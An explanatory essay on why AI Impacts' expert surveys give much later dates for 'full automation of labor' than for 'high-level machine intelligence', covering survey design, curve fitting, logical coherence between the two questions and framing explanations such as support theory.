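# Combining forecasts of the same AI milestone when the questions are worded differently

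## The two survey questions and the answers they received

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work better and more cheaply than people can. Some of the researchers, chosen at random, were asked about "every task", and others about "all occupations". The average forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, call the two milestones "quite similar" in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

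Governments and companies want dates like these for planning. Nobody can calculate them from past frequencies, because no machine has yet replaced all human labour, so much of the evidence is expert judgement. The usual approach is to combine many people's judgements into a single forecast, which is fairly simple when everyone has answered the same question. Here the questions were at least worded differently, and the gap between the two dates is too large to ignore. Someone who began a career in 2023 could expect to still be working in 2047 but would almost certainly be dead by 2116.

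The survey's term for the milestone about tasks is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and its term for the milestone about occupations is "full automation of labor" (FAOL). These names suggest that one milestone is a kind of mind and the other a state of the economy, which is a bigger difference than the definitions support. "Task wording" and "occupation wording" are less misleading labels.

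### Who answers, and which question they get

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its organisers write to researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. Through 2022 these venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. That year they collected about 21,800 names, found e-mail addresses for 20,066, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents could claim $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 15 minutes.

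A response rate of 15% leaves room for bias. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had been undergraduates there expected the task milestone about 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The published dates may therefore be a little earlier or later than the field as a whole would predict. Such bias is a much weaker explanation for the gap between the two dates, because each respondent saw a wording chosen at random.

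The organisers send most questions to only a random fraction of the respondents so that they can cover many topics without a long questionnaire, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains. In 2023 they obtained 1,714 usable answers to the task wording and 774 to the occupation wording. The numbers differ because the organisers chose the size of each group in advance, partly by how important they thought the question was, and not because researchers declined to answer the occupation question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

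Every respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the *fixed-probabilities format*, the organisers name the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and the respondent says how many years it will take to reach each. In the *fixed-years format*, the organisers name the years and the respondent gives the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each. Half of the respondents got each format, again at random, and kept it throughout the questionnaire. The fixed years are normally 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but the task wording uses 40 instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early round, which the organisers have kept so that the rounds remain comparable. The published results combine both formats, although the fixed-years format regularly yields later dates.

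### The two definitions

The task wording defines the milestone in one step, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondent has to imagine the whole range of human tasks at once.

The occupation question defines full automation of labor in two steps. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable", which is then explained as the point at which, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task". The word "task" therefore also appears in the definition of the occupation milestone, where it means a whole job.

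Both questions use the same standard of performance and give respondents the same two instructions. The first is to disregard work in which being human is itself an advantage, with jury service as the example. The second is "Think feasibility, not adoption", which means respondents should consider whether machines could do the work, not whether any employer would use them. The definitions differ in their unit, tasks or occupations, and slightly in tense, since machines "can accomplish" the tasks but "could be built" to do the jobs.

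The two questions also appear in different contexts. Only the task wording comes with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The occupation wording, unlike the task wording, follows a series of other forecasts. Respondents first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last that machines can replace, and estimate when that will happen. The experiment therefore compares two blocks of questions, not just the words "task" and "occupation". Grace and colleagues do not claim to know what produces the gap.

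### From three answers to a curve

A forecast of this kind is a *cumulative probability*, the probability that the milestone has been reached by a given year. It cannot be lower for a later year than for an earlier one, because a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2050. The organisers discard answers in which it is.

Suppose a respondent in 2023 gets the task wording in the fixed-probabilities format and answers 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These are the median answers to the three questions, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data. They fix three points on a curve: 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073. Between those points, we know only that the curve does not go down.

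Grace and colleagues fill in the rest with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start from zero at the date of the survey and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine each member of the family, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and the probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. The fitting procedure looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. For the imaginary respondent, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 years come very close. That curve gives 10.5%, 51% and 89% at the three points where the answers were 10%, 50% and 90%. It also gives 25% for 2033 and 70% for 2053, two figures that the respondent never stated.

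A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it cannot match every set of three answers exactly, and for some respondents the fit is poor. Adamczewski shows one respondent who put the chance at 90% after 150 years, where the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. He informally estimates that the fit is badly wrong for more than 15% of the responses he examined. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers, the average over all respondents barely changed. The choice of curve therefore matters for estimating what a particular person believes, but it has very little effect on the dates of 2047 and 2116.

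### Mean and median

The *median year* of a single curve is the year in which it reaches 50%. For the imaginary respondent that is 2043, give or take the error of the fit. The median of a group of answers, by contrast, is the middle answer when they are sorted. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number.

A few extreme answers can badly distort the mean of forecasts given in years. Among respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance under the occupation wording, Adamczewski reports a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. The mean is so large because some people wrote "never" or "infinity", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years. Three such entries among some 390 answers (roughly half of the 774) are enough to produce it. They barely affect the median, which would be the same if those answers were any other numbers above it.

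Grace and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging probabilities instead of years. For each calendar year, they take the mean of the probabilities from all respondents' curves, and these means form the survey's overall curve. Since a probability must lie between 0 and 100%, no single respondent can change the mean very much. A respondent who thinks the milestone will never come contributes 0% for every year.

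Even so, the mean of probabilities may be far from what a typical respondent thinks. If three people put the chance by 2060 at 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. The occupation answers are skewed in the same way for 2040 and 2060. Adamczewski found that a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, so the mean is well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into one cluster near zero and another near certainty. Most respondents think the milestone is almost certain by 2500, and the lower probabilities from the rest pull the mean down.

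"50% by 2116" therefore means that the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50% in that year. It does not mean that half of the researchers expect full automation by then, or that the typical researcher would name 2116.

The gap between the wordings is present in the raw answers, so this processing did not create it. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for the task wording and 40, 70 and 100 years for the occupation wording. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of the task milestone within 20 years and a 2% chance of the occupation milestone in the same period. The slip in the longest period makes the contrast sharper, if anything, because the median was 50% for tasks within 40 years and 10% for occupations within 50.

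The size of the gap depends on the probability at which one measures it. The average forecasts reach 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years. At 50%, the gap is 69 years. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the curves reached 80% in 2110 for tasks and in 2843 for occupations. The 2843 date reflects a minority who doubt that the milestone will ever come, so nobody should read it as a literal prediction.

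### Results in four rounds

The organisers asked almost identical questions in the other rounds, and similar gaps appeared. The table shows the year when the average forecast reaches 50%.

| Round | Task wording | Occupation wording | Gap in years | Answers (task / occupation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 259 / 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 461 / 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 1,714 / 774 |
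| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 1,580 respondents in the analysis |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The counts for 2016 include answers that later cleaning might have removed. AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round only in September 2026. The figures for that round deserve a little more caution because they come second-hand from an October 2026 article in Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, not the survey's own paper. According to Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, received 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake. Portfolio also reports the organisers' warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws from.

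Sources differ on some of these dates. For the task wording in 2022, some give 2059 and others 2060. The organisers first reported 2059, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the 2023 results, attribute the later figure to small changes in the code and better data cleaning. Portfolio still uses 2059. For the occupation wording in 2016, the published paper has 2138 in its table and 2136 in its text, without an explanation. For the occupation wording in 2023, the paper has 2116, while Adamczewski, who wrote new code for his reanalysis, gets 2110. Differences of a few years are unsurprising for the occupation wording because its curve climbs by only about half a percentage point a year near the midpoint, so a change of three points in the average moves the date by six years. All of these differences are much smaller than the gap between the two wordings.

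The gap exceeded sixty years in each of the first three rounds and was 56 years in the fourth. The gap in years has shrunk as both dates have come closer to the present, but the occupation milestone has become more distant in proportion to the task milestone. In 2016 the task milestone was 45 years from the survey date and the occupation milestone 122, or 2.7 times as far. The ratio was about 3.7 in 2022, 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in the last round, when the distances were 18 and 74 years. The low ratio of 2016 is weak evidence because it rests on 97 answers about occupations, but the later rounds still offer no sign that researchers have come to treat the two questions as one.

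The 2023 survey added four venues, which could have affected the comparison with 2022. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about a quarter of a year for the task wording and about six years for the occupation wording. These differences are small compared with the respective drops of 13 and 48 years between the two surveys.

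Researchers gave all of these answers before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The most recent answers are from December 2024, and the data were more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published them. Opinion in the field can change quickly, since the drops of 13 and 48 years took place within about fourteen months. The dates of 2042 and 2098 are good evidence of how the same population responds to two wordings, but much weaker evidence of what AI researchers would say today.

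## Whether the two wordings describe the same event

The dates 2047 and 2116 conflict only if the two milestones are the same event or are logically connected. If full automation of labor is harder to achieve than high-level machine intelligence, a researcher can expect it decades later without inconsistency. Anyone pooling the answers therefore has to settle how the two questions are related.

### Equivalence, implication and association

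Two questions are *equivalent* when they have the same answer in every possible future. "Will it be colder than 0 °C tonight?" and "Will it be colder than 32 °F tonight?" are equivalent, so giving them different probabilities is a mistake. One question *implies* another when a yes to it guarantees a yes to the other, but not the reverse. A night colder than −10 °C is also colder than 0 °C, so a night below 0 °C must be at least as probable as a night below −10 °C. Two questions are *associated* when the answer to one is evidence about the answer to the other but doesn't guarantee it. Frost makes snow more likely, but either can happen without the other, so a forecaster may give either of them the higher probability.

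Probabilities that respect such relations are *coherent*. A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong, but an incoherent one cannot be right about everything.

The survey's organisers have always treated the two milestones as closely related. The questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used labels a block of occupation questions "HLMI via jobs", which suggests that they are another way of asking about HLMI, and AI Impacts' write-up of that round calls the occupation milestone "conceptually similar". But similarity is not a logical relation, so it doesn't limit how far apart the two probabilities can be. Adamczewski goes further and argues that both questions should in principle get the same prediction, which amounts to treating the milestones as equivalent.

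*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, presents the 69-year gap as a framing effect, which assumes that the two wordings are equivalent. But it misstates the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence, describing it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Under that definition, a later date for full automation would be coherent. Machines that beat people at every occupation must also match a typical person at most of them, so full automation could not come first.

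### From every task to every occupation

With the survey's actual definitions, the implication seems to run the other way. Grace and colleagues point out that occupations are naturally understood as complex tasks, as composed of tasks, or as closely connected with one of these. Reaching the task milestone would then either imply that machines had already reached the occupation milestone or suggest that they were close to it. Only "imply" gives a strict rule, since "close" would let occupations lag by some years. The strict version of the argument has four premises:

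1. Every occupation either is a complex task or consists of tasks.
2. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do each of them better and more cheaply than people can also do the whole occupation better and more cheaply.
3. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.
4. Both questions leave out the same advantages of being human.

If all four are true, then by the time machines can do every task they can also do every occupation.

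The premise about feasibility is the safest, since both questions include the same instruction on it. The phrase "could be built" in the occupation wording also supports the argument. A machine that can already do a job must be buildable, and it may have been buildable for some years before anybody built it. If respondents noticed this difference in wording, it should have made their occupation dates earlier.

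The premise about human advantages may fail even though both questions use the example of jury service, because one tells respondents to ignore certain "aspects of tasks" and the other certain "aspects of occupations". For example, surgeons sometimes have to tell a family that an operation has failed, and most families would probably rather hear this from a person. A respondent with the task wording might exclude the whole conversation, while a respondent with the occupation wording might keep it because it is plainly part of a surgeon's job. The occupation would then include work that "every task" leaves out. The premise holds if respondents ignore only the family's preference for a human being and still count the conversation as work that a machine must do well.

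The rest of a surgeon's job poses little difficulty for the argument. Reading a scan, cutting, stitching and deciding when to stop are all tasks in the ordinary sense, and most people would also call a whole operation a task. The definition does not exclude physical work.

Managers are a harder case because only some of their work comes in definite pieces, such as approving a budget or interviewing a candidate. They are also responsible for whatever else comes up, and have to notice that something needs doing before anyone has described it as a task. If a "task" is a bounded piece of work with a recognisable end, this open-ended responsibility is not one, and machines could do every task without being able to manage a department. But if a "task" is anything an employer can pay a person to do, running a department for a year is also a task. Respondents to the survey named occupations they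 expected to be among the last to become automatable. Management was the fourth most common category, with 49 answers, after computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare practice (56).

Some work has parts that machines can do separately but not together. A primary-school teacher explains fractions, keeps order and notices that one child is upset, all at once. There might be one machine that explains better than any teacher, another that keeps better order and a third that reads faces better, but no machine or team of machines that could teach the class.

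Machines can also be cheaper than a worker at every task in a job but more expensive for the job as a whole. Suppose a worker does ten tasks in a day at $20 each, or $200 in all, and machines can do each task for $15. The tasks would cost $150 by machine, but if each of the nine handovers between machines costs $8, the total rises to $222.

Researchers who measure automation often treat work as a list of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. If recent trends continue, they expect that by 2030 the models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. If a job consisted of ten such tasks, each with a 95% success rate and independent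 failures, the models would get the whole job right only about 60% of the time. This does not refute the second premise, because people fail too, and a machine that was more reliable than a person at each of ten independent tasks would also be more likely to get all ten right. The premise fails only when the tasks depend on one another, as they do for the teacher, or when joining them takes a lot of extra work.

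One can reply that joining the parts is itself a task, so "every task" covers it. If no machine can teach the whole class, human workers still do something better than machines, and machines have not reached the task milestone. This reply is correct if "task" is broad enough to include a whole job, in which case the second premise is unnecessary. If "task" means only a bounded piece of work, both the reply and the implication fail.

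The text of the questions supports the broad sense. The task wording puts no upper limit on the size of a task, and the occupation wording refers to a whole job as "the task". But the respondents who were asked about tasks did not see the occupation wording, so they did not have that hint.

Another question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) comes close to addressing the relation directly. It asked 282 respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and then to estimate how likely machines are to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" soon afterwards. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These answers fit both senses of "every task". A respondent who took the phrase to include whole jobs would think that machines were already better at all professions, and would estimate only how long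 they would take to become vastly better. A respondent with the narrow sense in mind might have given the same figures because they expected professions to lag behind tasks.

Even in the broad sense, the argument does not show that the two wordings describe the same event. A machine could be a better and cheaper surgeon overall while a human surgeon was still better at one kind of stitch. Machines would then have reached the occupation milestone but not the task milestone. Taken literally, "every task" is the more demanding standard, so a careful respondent should date it no earlier than "all occupations".

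### What the implication requires of the answers

Let T be the event that machines have reached the task milestone by a certain year, and O the event that they have reached the occupation milestone by the same year. If T implies O, every future that contains T also contains O, and there may be further futures that contain O alone. In symbols,

P(O) = P(T) + P(O without T) ≥ P(T).

The occupation milestone must be at least as likely as the task milestone by any given year. For example, somebody who gives the task milestone a 50% chance by 2047 must give the occupation milestone at least a 50% chance by then. The occupation milestone must therefore reach any given probability no later than the task milestone does.

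The survey answers run the other way. The clearest comparison uses the raw answers in the fixed-years format, which need no fitted curve. Adamczewski's reanalysis gives these figures for 2023:

| Period | Tasks: mean | Tasks: median | Occupations: mean | Occupations: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 12.3% | 2% |
| 40 years (tasks), 50 years (occupations) | 54.6% | 50% | 24.7% | 10% |

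The comparison in the last row is valid even though the periods differ, because the extra ten years can only raise the occupation figure, which is still less than half the task figure.

Grace and colleagues show that the average forecasts for surgeons and for AI researchers both reach a 50% probability later than the forecast for every task, so the conflict does not depend on some obscure occupation that is much harder than all the others. Full automation of labor would require machines to master these two occupations and every other one, and the forecast for "all occupations" comes later than the forecast for either one, as it should.

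The answers to the task questions are also odd, because the average respondent expects machines to master "every task" before they solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because machines can be better than human workers at mathematics without solving a problem that no human has solved.

### Why random assignment makes a test possible

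The survey put each respondent in only one of the two groups, so no one gave a pair of answers that could be checked against the inequality. It is still possible to test whether everyone obeys it.

Suppose each respondent has two answers, one for each wording, but gives only the one for the wording they see. If every respondent's occupation probability is at least as high as their task probability, the mean and median of all the occupation answers must be at least as high as those of all the task answers. This holds for the median because anyone whose task answer reaches a given threshold, say 30%, also has an occupation answer that reaches it. Because the wordings were assigned at random, each group's answers are a fair sample of what all the respondents would have said to that wording. If the occupation group's mean or median is lower than the task group's by more than sampling error can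 explain, at least some respondents would give a lower probability for occupations than for tasks.

Sampling error cannot explain the gap. For the 20-year period, the mean is 34.7% across 837 answers about tasks in the fixed-years format and 12.3% across roughly 387 about occupations, a difference of 22.4 percentage points. Answers between 0 and 100% with a mean *m* have a standard deviation of at most √(*m*(100 − *m*)), which is 47.6 points for tasks and 32.8 for occupations. Even with these maximum values, the standard error of the difference (its typical sampling error) is only about 2.3 points, and the observed difference is more than nine times as large.

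Skipped answers don't explain the gap either. Every question in the survey got an answer from at least 90.3% of the people who saw it. If a tenth of the people who saw the occupation question had skipped it, and all of them would have answered 100%, including them would raise the mean from 12.3% to about 21%, still far below 34.7%.

The published figures give a minimum for the share of respondents who would date the occupation milestone later than the task milestone. In the fixed-probabilities format, 85% of the task respondents gave 50 years or less for an even chance, while at least half of the occupation respondents gave 70 years or more. If all respondents had answered both questions, about 85% would have put the task milestone within 50 years, and at most half would have put the occupation milestone within 50 years. So at least 35%, give or take sampling error, would have put tasks within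 50 years and occupations beyond. The total share who would date occupations later than tasks could be anything from 35% to 100%.

Some of these people may be incoherent, in that they would accept the implication if somebody pointed it out but would not have respected it in their answers. Others may take "task" in the narrow sense, in which case there is no implication and they have made no mistake. The test cannot tell these groups apart or identify any member of either, because nobody's second answer is known. It would also miss violations that cancelled out, so some respondents could have broken the rule even if the group means had been in the right order.

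### The clause about disruption

The two sets of answers could also be consistent because only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Strictly, then, the task answers are *conditional probabilities*, the chance of the milestone if no such disruption happens. The occupation answers cover all futures, including those in which a war or a pandemic halts research. A researcher who thinks such a disaster likely could coherently give a high probability for tasks and a low one for occupations, even without reading "task" narrowly.

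If the two milestones are the same event, the chance of a major disruption would have to be at least 60% to explain the gap between the forecasts. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the task curve reaches 50% in 2047 and the occupation curve reaches 20% only in 2051. Suppose 40 out of 100 equally likely futures are undisturbed. Machines can do every task by 2047 in half of those, and if the milestones are the same event, they can then do every occupation too. That already gives 20 futures with full automation of labor by 2047. The occupation curve doesn't reach 20% until four years later, so at most 40 futures can be undisturbed, and the other 60 or more must include a major disruption.

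In general, let N be the event that no major disruption happens before the year in question. Then

P(O) ≥ P(N) × P(O | N) ≥ P(N) × P(T | N),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first step holds because automation in undisturbed futures is only part of all the automation there could be, and the second because T implies O. Dividing by P(T | N) shows that P(N) is at most P(O) / P(T | N). The chance of disruption is therefore at least 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%. Full equivalence is not required for this, only the implication from tasks to occupations.

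The raw answers imply an even stricter requirement. Their ten-year means of 6.0% and 18.3% give a minimum of 67%, and the disruption would have to come by 2033, because a later one could not prevent anything due by then.

These minimums assume that a disruption rules out full automation by the year in question. If full automation by 2047 still had a 10% chance in the disrupted futures, the required chance of disruption would rise from 60% to 75%. A brief crisis would not be enough to explain the 69-year gap, because a war that set research back by five years would delay the milestone by only about five years.

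The 60% figure is also less firm than it looks, because the calculation treats the survey averages as if they were one person's beliefs. Suppose half of the respondents were certain that the task milestone would come by 2047 and the other half were certain that it would not, so that the average was 50%. Only the first half would need a disruption to explain a low occupation forecast. If they put the chance of disruption at 60% and the others put it at zero, the average occupation forecast would be 20%, as required, but the average chance of disruption would be only 30%. The 60% figure is right for the average respondent if expectations of disruption are unrelated to expectations about tasks. Without that assumption, the forecasts imply only that the average chance of disruption is at least the difference between them, 50 − 20 = 30%.

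The survey has no question about disruptions to science in general. The closest questions are about whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, the version limited to the next 100 years had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. In the December 2024 round, the version without a time limit had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Something much less severe, or unrelated to AI, could also cause a major disruption to science, so these answers do not rule out 60%. But respondents would then have to think that some disaster will more likely than not cripple research within a decade or two, which is hard to believe of a group that mostly expects AI progress to continue.

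The explanation also depends on the occupation respondents having considered disasters, which their question didn't mention. If they took normal conditions for granted, as people often do when forecasting technology, then both groups answered under the same assumption and the clause explains none of the gap.

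## Why the two wordings get such different answers

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". According to Portfolio, the organisers say the same about the fourth round, adding only that the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. In their announcement of the 2022 round, *2022 ai expert survey results*, they had already conceded that the headline date was biased because it left out the occupation answers, which had been "strikingly later" in 2016.

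The two versions of the questionnaire differ in several ways, so the results cannot show which difference caused the gap in answers. One difference is the clause about disruption to science, which could explain the gap only if respondents thought a disaster was likely. Respondents may also have read "task" narrowly, taken "full automation" to mean actual adoption, or been influenced by the questions that came just before.

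Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence, or something similar, would be developed. Most of the others probably worked out a date on the spot, and people who do that rely on whatever cues the questionnaire gives them.

### "Task" in a narrow sense

Respondents may have taken "task" to mean only a bounded piece of work. In that case "every task" would not include the open-ended parts of jobs, and the milestone would seem closer. Or they may have associated "task" only with mental work, and "occupation" with physical work as well. The gap would then be the extra time that researchers expect robots to need.

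The survey's other answers give little support to the idea that physical work explains the difference. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 tasks, and in the average forecast, all but six have at least an even chance of being achieved by AI within ten years. Only one of those six is physical, installing the electrical wiring in a new house. The other five are deducing the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, conducting and writing up a machine-learning study, proving publishable theorems, and solving a famous open math problem. Folding laundry and assembling LEGO sets are expected sooner than all six. Of the four occupations in the survey, AI researcher is expected to be automated last, after surgeon, although it is a desk job. Computing and mathematics also ranked first among the occupations that respondents expected to take longest to automate.

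There is better evidence that respondents think of tasks as bounded. One of the 39 tasks is to take a given one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. The average forecast date for this task is earlier than the date for "every task", while the date for replacing AI researchers is later. So respondents expect machines to write acceptable papers before they can replace AI researchers. The task leaves out some of the hardest parts of a researcher's job, such as finding questions worth asking and deciding when to abandon a project.

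This comparison is imperfect because the questions about single tasks set a lower bar. They ask when one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system within a year if it chose to. The paper also only has to be acceptable, whereas machines have to beat people at an occupation.

The organisers also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. When the organisers extended progress at the same pace, the median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years that the average forecast gives for an even chance of the task milestone, and far from the 93 years for the occupation milestone. Respondents may therefore be answering the task question by extending recent progress on the well-defined problems that AI researchers study. This evidence is only suggestive,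 since nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do every task.

A survey could test the narrow reading by showing a random half of the people given the task wording an extra sentence, such as "Count whole jobs, for example running a hospital department for a year, as tasks." If the narrow reading causes the gap, their dates should move most of the way towards the occupation dates. A separate version with the sentence "Include physical as well as mental work" would show whether some respondents had left out physical work.

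### Feasibility and adoption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without human workers. Respondents who pictured such an economy would have estimated when employers will actually have replaced everyone, adding years for regulation, investment and habit. The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" rules out this reading, but people often skim instructions.

The phrase has misled at least one set of readers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, says the occupation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's instruction and definition both exclude deployment. The mistake is striking because the review separates capability, deployment and social transformation, and warns that forecasters confuse them. It is still weak evidence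 of how the survey's respondents read the phrase, because language models wrote most of the review's prose and a summary written years later doesn't show what researchers had in mind when they had the instruction in front of them.

The name of the task milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", could mislead people too. An older questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used the same term for something easier, doing most human professions as well as a typical human, and the review attaches that definition to the name. A respondent who remembered the older meaning would have given an earlier date for tasks. The organisers could test the effect of both milestones' names by printing the definitions without them.

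Respondents do not seem to have ignored the instruction throughout, because their forecasts for single occupations do not look like forecasts of adoption. The average forecast for retail salespeople and truck drivers is only about a decade away, which leaves little time to replace truck fleets and refit shops after the technology works. Respondents may still have followed the instruction for single occupations and forgotten it at the final question, where the phrase "full automation of labor" first appears.

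The adoption reading also doesn't easily explain the size of the gap. The RAND review cites research on the electrification of American factories, which found that sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Even a forty-year delay would account for little more than half of the 69-year gap. Respondents would also have to expect employers to keep paying people for decades to do work that machines could do better for less money. That might happen in a few protected professions, and one is enough to delay the automation of "all occupations". But it is a very specific belief to attribute to hundreds of researchers who were told to ignore adoption.

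The best test would be to ask some respondents, side by side, when machines could do every occupation and when they actually will, and to ask others only the first question. Seeing both questions makes the distinction obvious. If respondents have been including adoption time in their feasibility answers, those who see both questions should give an earlier feasibility date than those who see only the first.

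### The questions that come first

Just before the main question, respondents with the occupation wording consider four individual occupations and try to think of one that will be among the last to be automated. Respondents with the task wording have considered four individual tasks from the list of 39. People may treat these examples as a sample of what "all occupations" or "every task" covers.

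The two samples differ in difficulty. If each task was equally likely to appear, the chance that a respondent saw none of the six tasks more than ten years away was

33/39 × 32/38 × 31/37 × 30/36 ≈ 50%.

Only about one respondent in ten saw the open problem in mathematics, but everyone given the occupation wording had to consider surgeons and AI researchers, two occupations with later forecasts than any of the 39 tasks.

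The easy tasks may matter less than this suggests. Each task received around 250 estimates and each respondent considered four tasks, so about 2,400 people must have answered such questions, but only 1,714 gave a usable answer to the task wording. Even if the 2,400 include everyone who gave no usable answer to either wording, several hundred people with the occupation wording must also have considered single tasks. If they did so before the main question, the two groups differed in whether they had considered the example occupations, not the tasks.

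The search for a last occupation seems especially likely to matter. Grace and colleagues compared the 50% dates from 2022 and 2023 in the fixed-probabilities format, using trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The date for full automation came 37.5 years closer, and the date for the occupation that respondents had named as one of the last came 31.7 years closer. The date for surgeons came only 5.9 years closer, and the date for truck drivers hardly changed. The 95% intervals are wide, at 13 to 62 years for full automation and about 5 to 59 for the last occupation, but the pattern suggests that people base their date for full automation on the hardest job to automate that they can think of.

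That is a sensible way to answer, because the date for "all occupations" is set by the slowest one. The task question doesn't similarly prompt respondents to look for the hardest task. The occupation wording may therefore produce more careful answers, and the task dates may be too early because respondents forgot the difficult cases.

However, the prompt cannot explain the whole difference. Respondents forecast dates for surgeons and AI researchers before they have to name a last occupation, and those dates are already later than the other group's date for every task. Something about occupations in general, or about these particular ones, also makes the forecasts later.

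The organisers could separate the effect of the word from the effect of the preceding questions by using four versions of the questionnaire. Two would ask about tasks and two about occupations, and one of each pair would first list examples and ask respondents to name the hardest case. If these preceding questions cause the gap between tasks and occupations, it should disappear when neither version includes them and be small when both do. If the word causes it, the gap should appear in both comparisons. With 200 fixed-years answers per version, the standard error of a difference in the 20-year mean would be at most about 4 percentage points, much less than the observed difference of 22.4 points.

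AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023, which can be used for a partial test without a new survey. Respondents received their four tasks at random, so anyone can check whether people who saw harder tasks gave later dates for "every task". A clear difference would show that the examples influence what people take the phrase to include.

### Support theory and the ways to fail

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge the probability of an event's description rather than of the event itself, so spelling out the event's parts can change their answer. In one of their experiments, participants gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Other participants judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes,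 which adds up to 73% for the same deaths.

In the theory, each description *A* has a *support* s(*A*), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that *A* is true, and not a rival description *R*, is

P(A, R) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(R)).

If *A* can happen in two separate ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then under the theory s(*A*) ≤ s(*A*₁) + s(*A*₂). Naming the ways reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more vivid, which raises the total support.

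Full automation by 2043 requires success in every occupation, so failure to reach it can happen in several separate ways, as a death from natural causes can. Machines might be unable to replace surgeons, AI researchers, or whichever occupation the respondent named as one of the last. The questions before the occupation milestone draw attention to these ways to fail, so support theory predicts that respondents will judge failure more likely and give a later date. The survey answers fit that prediction.

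A rough calculation also fits. According to the formula, the odds against the milestone are the support for failure divided by the support for success. If the list multiplied the support for failure by a fixed factor, the odds against the milestone should rise by that factor in every period. The mean answers that Adamczewski reports for the fixed-years format give these odds:

| Period | Odds against, tasks | Odds against, occupations | Ratio |
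|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.5 to 1 | 15.7 to 1 | 3.5 |
| 20 years | 1.9 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 | 3.8 |
| 40 years (tasks), 50 years (occupations) | 0.8 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 3.7 |

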